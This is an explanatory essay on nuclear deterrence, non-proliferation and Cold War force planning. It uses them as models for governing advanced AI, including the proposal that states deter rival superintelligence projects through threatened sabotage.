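# Nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation as models for advanced AI: what scientists told governments and what AI laboratories would have to share

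## Nuclear weapons, advanced AI and the experts governments rely on

Since 1945, governments have tried to manage the danger of nuclear weapons mainly through deterrence and non-proliferation. Deterrence means preventing an action, such as an attack, by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. Both depend on knowledge that politicians and generals lacked and could not have worked out themselves, such as how large an explosion a few kilograms of metal can produce, whether a rival has tested a bomb, and which materials a treaty would have to track. Scientists supplied it, often in secret, and were sometimes wrong.

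Over the past decade researchers, and more recently company founders and politicians, have suggested handling the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) like nuclear weapons, with international inspectors, controls on key ingredients or some form of deterrence between rival states. Any such policy soon raises the practical question of what a government has to learn from the people who build a dangerous technology before it can deter a rival or limit who else gets it.

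### Fission, fissile material and yield

The nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The National Research Council, in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), calls an arrangement of material critical when each fission causes exactly one more, and supercritical when each causes more than one. A reactor runs at the critical point, while a bomb has to go far past it. If every fission led to two more, 80 doublings would split a little over 10^24 nuclei, about as many as half a kilogram of uranium contains. In a bomb, those doublings take roughly a millionth of a second.

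Very few materials can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. The two most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. IEER's *What are fissile materials?* explains that only uranium-235 occurs in nature in any useful amount, and it makes up just 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A bomb-maker therefore has to either enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers want 90 percent or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes getting the material as a necessary but technically challenging step toward a weapon. In policy writing, "fissile material" usually means plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain this reaction, while physicists use "fissile" for atoms that keep a reaction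 going with slowed-down neutrons.

The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. The National Research Council puts it at 48 kilograms of uranium-235 or 10 kilograms of plutonium-239 for a bare metal sphere. A bomb can use less. A surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back inward cuts the critical mass by about half. Critical mass also falls with the square of density, so compressing the metal to twice its normal density would cut it to a quarter.

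Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of the chemical explosive TNT that would release the same amount. One ton of TNT counts as 4.2 billion joules. The first three nuclear bombs exploded, all in the summer of 1945, had yields between 10 and 20 kilotons (thousands of tons). Thermonuclear weapons, which add fusion to fission, can reach several megatons (millions of tons).

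### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Schaub (2009) describes deterrence as a comparison between the expected values of an adversary's two options, complying with a threat or defying it. The expected value of each option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its likelihood. Deterrence succeeds when defiance has a lower expected value than compliance. Deterrence by denial lowers the benefits of defiance, for instance with defenses good enough that an attack would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens harm in response, such as nuclear retaliation. The distinction goes back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose work Yamashita examines in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

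The choice between denial and punishment began as a technical question and later became a strategic one. In March 1940, more than five years before the first nuclear explosion, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a short paper for the British government on whether a uranium bomb could work. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they warned that no shelter would protect people on a large scale if Germany had such a bomb, and concluded: "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Denial looked hopeless to them on physical grounds, which left punishment as the remaining option.

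### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s many officials expected the bomb to spread widely. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Today nine do. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, argued in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that the forecasters had mistaken a political barrier for a technological one. Most of the countries that could have built a bomb, he said, weighed the benefits and drawbacks and chose not to. Even accurate technical advice about a state's capabilities is therefore a poor guide to its decisions.

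The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which states began signing in July 1968 and which entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it built a nuclear device later.

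The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between non-nuclear-weapon states and nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II). They also accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material (Article III), under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections to check that none of it goes into bombs. In return, they keep the right to use civilian nuclear technology and to take part in exchanges of equipment and information (Article IV). Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them (Article I). All members promise to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament (Article VI), but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspections to verify it.

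That imbalance has always strained the treaty. It has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In May 2026 the members' review conference closed without an agreed document for the third time running, mainly because of disagreement over Iran, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and the effectiveness of Article III still depends on how well inspectors can weigh and track metal.

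### Four kinds of technical input

Technical input here means the facts, estimates, measurements and advice that a policy depends on and that only specialists can supply. These four kinds of input go wrong in different ways.

**Estimates of what is possible.** Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235 and could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Both figures were far off, but their most important conclusion, that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was feasible, was right. According to the physicist Cameron Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), their formula gave a critical mass of around 600 grams, against a modern value of about 46 kilograms, because they had overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Their energy estimate was too low by a factor of ten or more. They named the critical mass as their one real uncertainty,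 said that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and proposed settling the point by separating a small sample and testing it. Their head of department passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on air warfare science. It led to a new committee, whose 1941 report influenced the American bomb program. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on that committee, so its chairman brought them in as consultants.

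**Measurements of what a rival has done.** A government learns little about a rival's progress by estimating its own prospects. Frisch and Peierls recognised this. They doubted that a German separation plant would be big enough to attract attention, and suggested watching the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best separation method. These were only weak clues. A real measurement came nine years later, in 1949, when American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from a Soviet test. Months earlier, a US intelligence report had put the most likely date of a first Soviet bomb at mid-1953.

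A treaty needs limits that inspectors can check. The IAEA's main one is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Physics determines only roughly what this number should be. George Moore points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already short. Any change is therefore a political fight among the member states as well as a scientific question.

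**Advice on what to do.** Frisch and Peierls disclaimed any expertise in strategy but urged Britain to start production as soon as possible, and Britain set up a bomb program. Many scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first bombs, wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government to enforce it. An article in Inkstick recounts how four scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics to ask how to set one up. More than 100 answered, but no government acted on the idea, and the arms race these scientists had predicted went ahead. They were right about the physics but had no special expertise in judging whether Stalin or Truman would give up sovereignty. Governments later gave scientists a more regular role through standing advisory committees, but scientists'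 technical expertise still did not extend to such political questions.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on its training data. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and run the model on suitable hardware. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying weights leaves no gap in an inventory, which is one of the biggest differences between AI models and nuclear material.

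A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some researchers instead define frontier models by the danger they pose. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reports one such definition in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which describes them as highly capable general models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. Once others overtake a dangerous model, it may no longer meet the first definition, but it is still dangerous and so still meets the second.

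Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Large amounts of it require many specialized chips, usually in big data centers, and governments can count chips and stop them at a border. Many proposals therefore treat compute the way nuclear policy treats fissile material. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects to the parallel in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He argues that the IAEA could work out its significant quantities largely from physical principles, while the danger of an AI model also depends on data, training methods and design, so there is no prospect yet of a comparable figure for compute.

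A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or help with a laboratory procedure. It is the closest AI equivalent to measuring a nuclear weapon's yield, though it is much less settled. Yield puts explosions of any size on a single scale, but models are what participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting called "spiky": very good at some tasks, unexpectedly bad at others, and sensitive to context. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not find a way to elicit it.

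### Who builds, and who knows first

Nuclear weapons laboratories worked for the state. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, under a contract with the US government, which paid for the work and decided who could read the results. The government did not have to ask its scientists what they had built, because it had ordered the work. AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, are private firms with customers and investors, and they are the first to learn what a new model can do. Governments then learn only what the law requires the company to disclose, what their own testers can find out, and what the company chooses to tell them.

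Funding has shifted from government toward private companies. By the Federation of American Scientists' figures, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion in today's terms, while current investment in AI data centers is more than $400 billion, most of it private. In one respect, Frisch and Peierls in 1940 were closer to today's AI laboratories than Los Alamos was, because they too were outsiders who knew something the government did not. But they had no product to sell, and they took their result to the authorities because it frightened them.

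OpenAI's founders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and people in Washington regularly call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Many critics of the nuclear comparison object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon while AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, and that there is no agreement yet on how dangerous AI is. Hatz's review of 43 studies that draw on the nuclear case discusses these objections. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 people from nuclear policy, national security and AI to discuss the comparison. The meeting's report calls it "informative and incomplete". Several participants thought the Manhattan Project was a poor model because the US government is not the main builder of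 AI systems and cannot rely on secrecy or direct control to manage them. They were also skeptical that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and saw more promise in small agreements and regular talks between experts.

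## How nuclear deterrence depended on technical calculation

Cold War strategists came to think that deterrence required assured retaliation, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing a first strike. Owning nuclear bombs is not enough, because bombs that a rival can destroy on the ground may even invite an attack. Whether a country could retaliate this way depends on how its own weapons and its rival's would perform in a kind of war that nobody has fought.

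Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Most commentators thought a few hydrogen bombs on each side were enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only an insane adventurer would attack the United States, even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that the chance of any one of the bombers surviving so large an attack was about one in a million, even if they were kept at ten separate places in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater. The few that happened to be in the air would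 have to get past alert Soviet air defenses.

He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Because the chances multiply, a bomber with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would complete its mission about one time in three.

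A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article described the planner's task as a recipe: decide what loss the enemy would find unacceptable, work out how many weapons would inflict it, allow for duds, misses and losses, estimate how much of the force would survive an attack, add a safety factor, "and presto!" The recipe was meant as a joke, because so many of the quantities were uncertain.

The effect of a nuclear weapon on a city was among the easier things to calculate. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometers by blast and fire, an area where about 100,000 people live in a typical large city. Leitenberg points out in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, an older paper released in 2026, that city targets are more or less constant, so the result depends mainly on the attacker's arsenal. Attacks on the other side's weapons,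 which strategists call counterforce, are much harder to calculate because they depend on how two forces interact.

### How many missiles survive

Suppose a country keeps one missile in each of 1,000 underground silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, a silo survives only when both fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, leaving 40 missiles. If the chance is 50 percent, 250 survive. In general, if an attacker aims n warheads at each of N silos, and each warhead has a chance p of destroying its silo, N(1 − p)^n missiles survive.

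The hard part is knowing p, which depends on the warhead's yield, accuracy and reliability and on the strength of the silo. Engineers describe accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. If that radius equals the distance within which an explosion would destroy the silo, p is 50 percent and 250 missiles survive. With the usual bell-curve model of misses, halving the radius raises p to about 94 percent and leaves four missiles. Achieving the same gain with a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield, because the distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of yield. If one warhead in five then fails to arrive, p falls from about 94 to 75 percent and about 60 missiles survive.

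A defender who misjudges the accuracy of the rival's missiles by a factor of two can be wrong about the surviving force by a factor of sixty. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in its 1979 study, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, that comparisons of the two sides' military effectiveness depended heavily on exact technical data, but that small errors in yield or accuracy hardly changed the estimates of civilian deaths, which were very uncertain anyway. Even an attack on silos alone would have killed an enormous number of civilians. In the lower range of estimates that the study compares, two 550-kiloton warheads per silo would kill 1 percent of Americans if both exploded in the air and 3 percent if one exploded on the ground.

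The formula also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. But the first explosion might destroy the second warhead before it arrived, and a flaw in the guidance system could throw every warhead off in the same direction. Neither side could test the assumption by rehearsing an attack with 2,000 warheads.

In the 1970s this uncertainty fed a long political dispute in Washington. Experts and politicians, many connected with the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby for stronger defenses, argued that the Soviet Union was building the means to destroy US missiles in a first strike. Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to reassess the intelligence, took the same view and influenced official estimates. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, later worked through Soviet records and rejected this view in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

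### Bomber bases, surprise attack and the missile gap

Wohlstetter had reached his view of deterrence through a practical question about where the Air Force should put its bombers. In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, which shortened the flight to the targets. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), he and three RAND colleagues compared this plan with several others, estimating what each would cost and how many bombers would survive to reach their targets. The overseas bases were also easy for Soviet bombers to reach, and a surprise attack could have destroyed much of the American force on the ground. The RAND team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling, which the Air Force largely accepted.

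The Air Force resisted similar advice later. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who also worked at RAND, wrote that Wohlstetter's frustration with the Air Force over another large study had prompted the 1958 article. Alain Enthoven, an economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon, had some sympathy with the officers. In a 1986 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said they had spent their careers building a flying force, and analysts were now telling them to put it in concrete. He described their attitude as "That's not why we went to flying school, to go underground."

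President Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger of surprise attack. Their report of February 1955 urged the government to speed up work on long-range missiles, develop shorter-range ones for launch from land or ships, and extend the radar line that would warn of bombers. Members also pressed for better aerial reconnaissance, including the U-2 spy plane. The panel expected a period in which each side would have enough large weapons to destroy the other whoever struck first. This was in effect a forecast of mutual assured retaliation, made several years before either side had a working intercontinental missile.

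A force that can survive an attack by 50 missiles may not survive one by 500, so planners also had to know how many missiles the rival had. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. That August, the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, which could photograph far more of the Soviet Union than spy planes had. In June 1961, US intelligence still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September, with more photographs, the estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25.

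In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the surviving US forces could do at least as much damage as the undamaged Soviet forces. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled in his 1986 interview for the series that the speech was meant to reassure allies and to let Moscow know that Washington understood the real balance. "There never was a missile gap," he said, "but there was fear of a missile gap." Kennedy expanded the missile force anyway. He had promised to restore American strength, and at his death he still considered doing so a major achievement.

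Before the satellites, even good analysts outside government worked with wrong facts. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had done military research during the war, wrote in 1956 that an intercontinental missile probably could not carry a hydrogen bomb. The Americans had already found a way to make the bomb small enough, but kept it secret. Wohlstetter observed that this one fact invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism. Inside information could also be unreliable, because contractors and the armed services oversold their weapons. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

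### How much destruction was enough

Under Kennedy, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara brought in analysts to compare the forces the armed services requested with what those forces would achieve. Enthoven led the group that became the Systems Analysis Office. Its main concern was whether American weapons would survive an attack. One or two missiles could destroy a base where some 15 B-52 bombers might be parked wing tip to wing tip, while a warhead that hit a silo of the new Minuteman intercontinental missile would destroy only one missile. The administration stopped producing bombers, retired the early missiles that stood above ground, and sped up the Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris programs.

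McNamara first considered a strategy of attacking Soviet forces and sparing cities. But according to Bundy, every new Soviet missile became another target, so there was no limit to what the Air Force could ask for. McNamara needed a goal that the United States could meet with a limited number of weapons, so he chose "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise Soviet attack.

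Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the standard in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian summarizes. US officials decided that the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be sufficient to deter. To find out what that required, the analysts calculated the damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads:

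| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (share of population) | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million (15%) | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million (21%) | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million (30%) | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million (39%) | 77% |

Enthoven used the phrase "flat of the curve" for the range in which adding warheads would achieve little more. Going from 400 warheads to 800 would destroy only another 1 percent of Soviet industry, because the first few hundred would already have hit the big industrial centers. But the extra 400 would still kill another 22 million people, so stopping the buildup also required a judgment that those deaths would add little to deterrence. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the 20 to 25 percent criterion was a judgment by the secretary of defense, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

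To decide how many missiles to buy, a country has to work backward from the table, which counts only warheads that explode on target. Suppose 200 warheads have to arrive, 25 percent of the missiles survive the first strike, 80 percent of the survivors work, and 90 percent of those get through the defenses. The country then needs 200 / (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1,100 single-warhead missiles. If only 4 percent survive, it needs nearly 7,000, even if the attacker still has only two warheads for each silo. The example uses illustrative percentages and leaves out the real force's bombers and submarines, but it shows how a dispute about Soviet accuracy could become a dispute about thousands of missiles.

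By Enthoven's account, the Air Force proposed about 2,400 Minuteman missiles, and Bundy recalled that some people in the service wanted as many as 10,000. McNamara stopped at 1,000. White House advisers looked at the same curves and noted that they were also fairly flat between 800 and 1,000. Enthoven conceded that this was a reasonable point, but the administration was already cutting many other weapons while the public worried about a Soviet buildup, and he thought there was a limit to how much it could cut. Bundy similarly explained that McNamara had to defend the budget in Congress. The calculations helped McNamara refuse the larger requests, but politics influenced the exact figure of 1,000 at least as much as they did.

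Assured destruction was a rule for deciding how large the nuclear force should be, and McNamara did not turn it into a war plan. Bundy knew of no instruction to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, to use the rule to choose targets. The command continued to aim at what it considered military targets, many of them in or near cities.

### The case against missile defense

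A defense that could stop most incoming warheads would upset these calculations. In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors. It was officially meant to protect the country against a small Chinese missile force that did not yet exist. It would also give some protection against an accidental Soviet launch and help defend the Minuteman silos. McNamara thought a full defense against the Soviet Union was not feasible at any price. George Rathjens and Carl Kaysen, two scholars who had advised the government on arms control, later wrote that the decision looked like election-year politics, since President Johnson had reason to fear Republican attacks if he built nothing.

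In March 1968, Scientific American published the best-known technical case against the system, by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. Bethe was a Nobel laureate who had helped design the first atomic bombs, and Garwin was a physicist at IBM. Both advised the government on weapons. Bethe had obtained the Defense Department's permission to use previously classified material, according to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel.

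Bethe and Garwin began with the physics of the long-range interceptor, Spartan, which was meant to destroy warheads in space. A balloon follows the same path there as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. An attacker can release dozens of balloons, or clouds of thin wire that reflect radar, and the defense cannot tell which objects to shoot at. The defense can wait until the atmosphere strips away the light decoys, but then it has only seconds left to hit the warhead with a short-range interceptor such as Sprint. Sprint can protect only a small area, so a national defense would need Sprints around every city.

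The radars were another weakness. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere leaves a region of electrically charged air that blocks or distorts radar signals, so an attacker could blind the radars by detonating one warhead ahead of the others. The defense's own nuclear interceptors could have the same effect. An attacker could also destroy the radars, or send more warheads than there were interceptors.

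Bethe and Garwin also argued that a defense takes years to build, so a rival can watch the construction and choose the cheapest way around it. The defender has to prepare for every method in advance and cannot test the whole system against a real attack. They concluded that even China could learn to get through Sentinel, and that the Soviet Union would probably respond by adding missiles, leaving the United States and the Soviet Union with larger arsenals but no safer.

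Pentagon analysts had found much the same about a larger system meant to stop Soviet missiles. Enthoven said it would probably have cost $40 billion or more and might have saved tens of millions of lives if the Soviet Union did not respond. But the Soviets could have canceled out that benefit with about $5 billion worth of decoys and multiple warheads. The United States was already taking such countermeasures itself. The Soviet defense around Moscow had fewer than 100 interceptors, and Primack and von Hippel say it gave the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of warheads that missiles could carry in groups and aim separately.

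The critics' numbers were uncertain too. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser and opposed Sentinel, told Time that analysts lacked vital data on both the attacking missiles and the defense: "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational." Any forecast of how many warheads would get through depended on such numbers, though the claim that decoys work in space did not. According to the historian Benjamin Wilson, whose book Matias reviews in *Strange Stability* (2026), the paper's first draft supported the weapon and both authors had contracts with weapons makers, which raises a question about their independence.

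Scientists had been making these arguments inside government for years, but Sentinel ran into serious trouble only when the Army tried to put it near people's homes. Eight of the first ten areas it planned to survey were near major cities. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, warned local newspapers and town meetings about the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the proposed site, the town dump. In Seattle, a physicist with a security clearance attended a classified briefing and told his colleagues that their arguments were right, but he could not tell them why.

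In March 1969 President Nixon changed the plan to Safeguard, a system that emphasized defending missile silos rather than cities. Silos were more promising to defend because they can survive a fairly near explosion, so interceptors can wait until the atmosphere has removed the decoys. The defense can also succeed even if some silos are lost. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the altered system as well. In *The Politics of ABM* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky observed that many supporters of missile defense had long believed in deterrence but were now questioning it, while opponents who had distrusted deterrence became its firmest defenders.

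The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, banned nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, one around the capital and one around a missile field. A later agreement cut this to one site. In *Missile Defense* (2001), Garwin wrote that the treaty codified the mutual vulnerability the two countries had lived with for years. Its terms closely fit the 1968 argument, since they allowed small defenses and ruled out the kind most likely to make the other side build more missiles. Bethe and Garwin were only part of the reason for the treaty. Cost and suburban opposition also weakened support for a large American system, Soviet leaders wanted to limit what the United States might build, and scientists from the two countries had been discussing the problem privately. The United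 States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### The objection that a few bombs are enough

Some people thought from the start that these calculations were unnecessary. In 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the economist Jacob Viner argued that the bomb would deter war because retaliation in kind was unavoidable, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. He reached this conclusion without any table of casualties.

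Bundy gave the objection its best-known form in "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. He argued that large numbers of thermonuclear weapons deter because they exist and because no one knows what would happen if they were used, whatever the strategy, declared policy or ratio of warheads. He called this existential deterrence. He had written in 1969 that a sane leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophe. On this view, whether the other side could destroy 20 or 30 percent of the population would not matter to a leader in a crisis. In a 1978 talk reported by The Harvard Crimson, Bundy said the United States needed much less than the forces for mutual assured destruction, and called many of the numbers in arms talks "mindless".

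He had some evidence from his time in government. In 1986 he said that soon after entering the White House in 1961, he had learned that each side already had a nuclear force the other was bound to respect. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and fell far short of McNamara's later standard. During the crises over Berlin and Cuba in the next two years, Kennedy had a large nuclear advantage and showed no wish to test it. This evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can know how the crises would have gone with a larger or smaller Soviet force, and both leaders had other reasons for caution.

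If Bundy was right, McNamara's criterion was too high. In the silo example, the 40 missiles left after the heavier attack would fall far short of putting 200 warheads on target, but they could still destroy dozens of cities, which Bundy would consider enough. But if the attacker's accuracy were twice as good as expected, only four missiles would survive, and some of those would be likely to fail or face a missile defense, leaving too few even by Bundy's standard. Existential deterrence allows a much larger margin of error, but someone still has to establish that the surviving force is not close to zero.

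Uncertainty alone may not supply that assurance. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker knows the number and accuracy of its own missiles much better than the defender does, and can choose the moment when the defender is weakest. If its planners become confident that they can destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces, the defender's uncertainty will not deter them.

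Bundy agreed that the weapons had to survive an attack. His 1983 essay assumed weapons that could still be used after the strongest possible surprise attack, and in the 1986 interview he called "a plainly survivable strategic deterrent" the most important single requirement. Submarines were the main way to meet it. Enthoven said Polaris missiles could wait under the sea for months, and an attacker's accuracy mattered little if the attacker could not locate the submarines. Experts then had to keep checking whether anyone had found a way to track them.

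## Whether states could deter each other's AI projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence to stop any state from building superintelligence alone, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it succeed. If every government expects this, none should try to build such a system alone. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without facing retaliation.

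Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that this standoff will arise by itself. They also recommend that governments make it safer by settling in advance how their responses would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and opening those centers to inspection. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), separates the forecast from the recommendation, since a standoff could be likely and still be a bad idea.

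The argument has five premises. Each needs technical facts, and many of those facts are in the hands of the rival's own companies.

| Premise | Technical facts it needs | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| A bid for AI dominance threatens rivals | How fast automated research would widen a lead; whether AI could neutralize nuclear forces | AI laboratories; weapons and submarine specialists in government |
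| Rivals can see it in time | How much computing power a project has, what methods it uses, how much research it has automated | The laboratory's staff; intelligence agencies, in part |
| Rivals can disable it | How concentrated the hardware is; how quickly the project could recover | Laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers; military planners |
| The target believes the threat | Whether the sabotage would work | The threatening government, which has reasons to hide its methods |
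| Sabotage does not start a wider war | What else the damaged data centers run; how the target would interpret an attack | Data center operators; the target's government |

### How likely sabotage would have to be

Suppose a government would gain G by reaching superintelligence first and lose L if a rival stopped its project, both measured against not racing. If q is the probability that the rival stops the project, the expected value of racing is (1 − q)G − qL. The threat should deter the government when this value is negative, which happens when q is greater than G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, q has to be above one half.

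To stop a project, a rival has to detect it, be able to disable it, and be willing to act. If the three are independent, the probability q that the rival stops the project is the product of their probabilities. When the gain equals the loss, q has to exceed 0.5 to deter the project. If the last two each have a probability of 0.8, the probability of detection then has to exceed 0.5/0.64, or about 0.78. If the gain is twice the loss, q has to exceed two thirds, but even certain detection would give a q of only 0.64.

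The first difficulty in deterring an AI project is how much a country could gain from it. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a large gain would give rivals a strong motive for sabotage, but it would also make the racing country very hard to deter, as David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He adds that leaders who dislike risk might give up a project even when the expected value favored continuing.

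The loss may also be too small to deter a country. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that a country whose project is sabotaged loses the project, which it would also have lost by stopping voluntarily. Compared with not racing, L is then little more than the money spent on the project. If L is a ninth of G, the rival's sabotage has to succeed nine times out of ten to deter the country.

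Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not prevent a race. They argue that a racing country would have to spend heavily on protection, might avoid the methods that most alarm its rivals, and would reveal its intentions if it refused all talks. That may be true, but slowing a race is a more modest aim than deterring one. Abecassis concludes that, to deter a country from racing, rivals would probably have to threaten other things it values as well as its AI project. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

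The formula also assumes that a country loses nothing by staying out. If a country expects its rival to race anyway, it loses S by staying out, and q has to exceed (G + S)/(G + L) to deter it. If S is at least as large as L, no threat of sabotage can deter it. Each government therefore needs evidence that the other is holding back too.

### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since the two seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a small lead could grow quickly through what they called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They quoted the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how far automated research could speed up progress, and argued that governments cannot base their security on the assumption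 that the companies are wrong.

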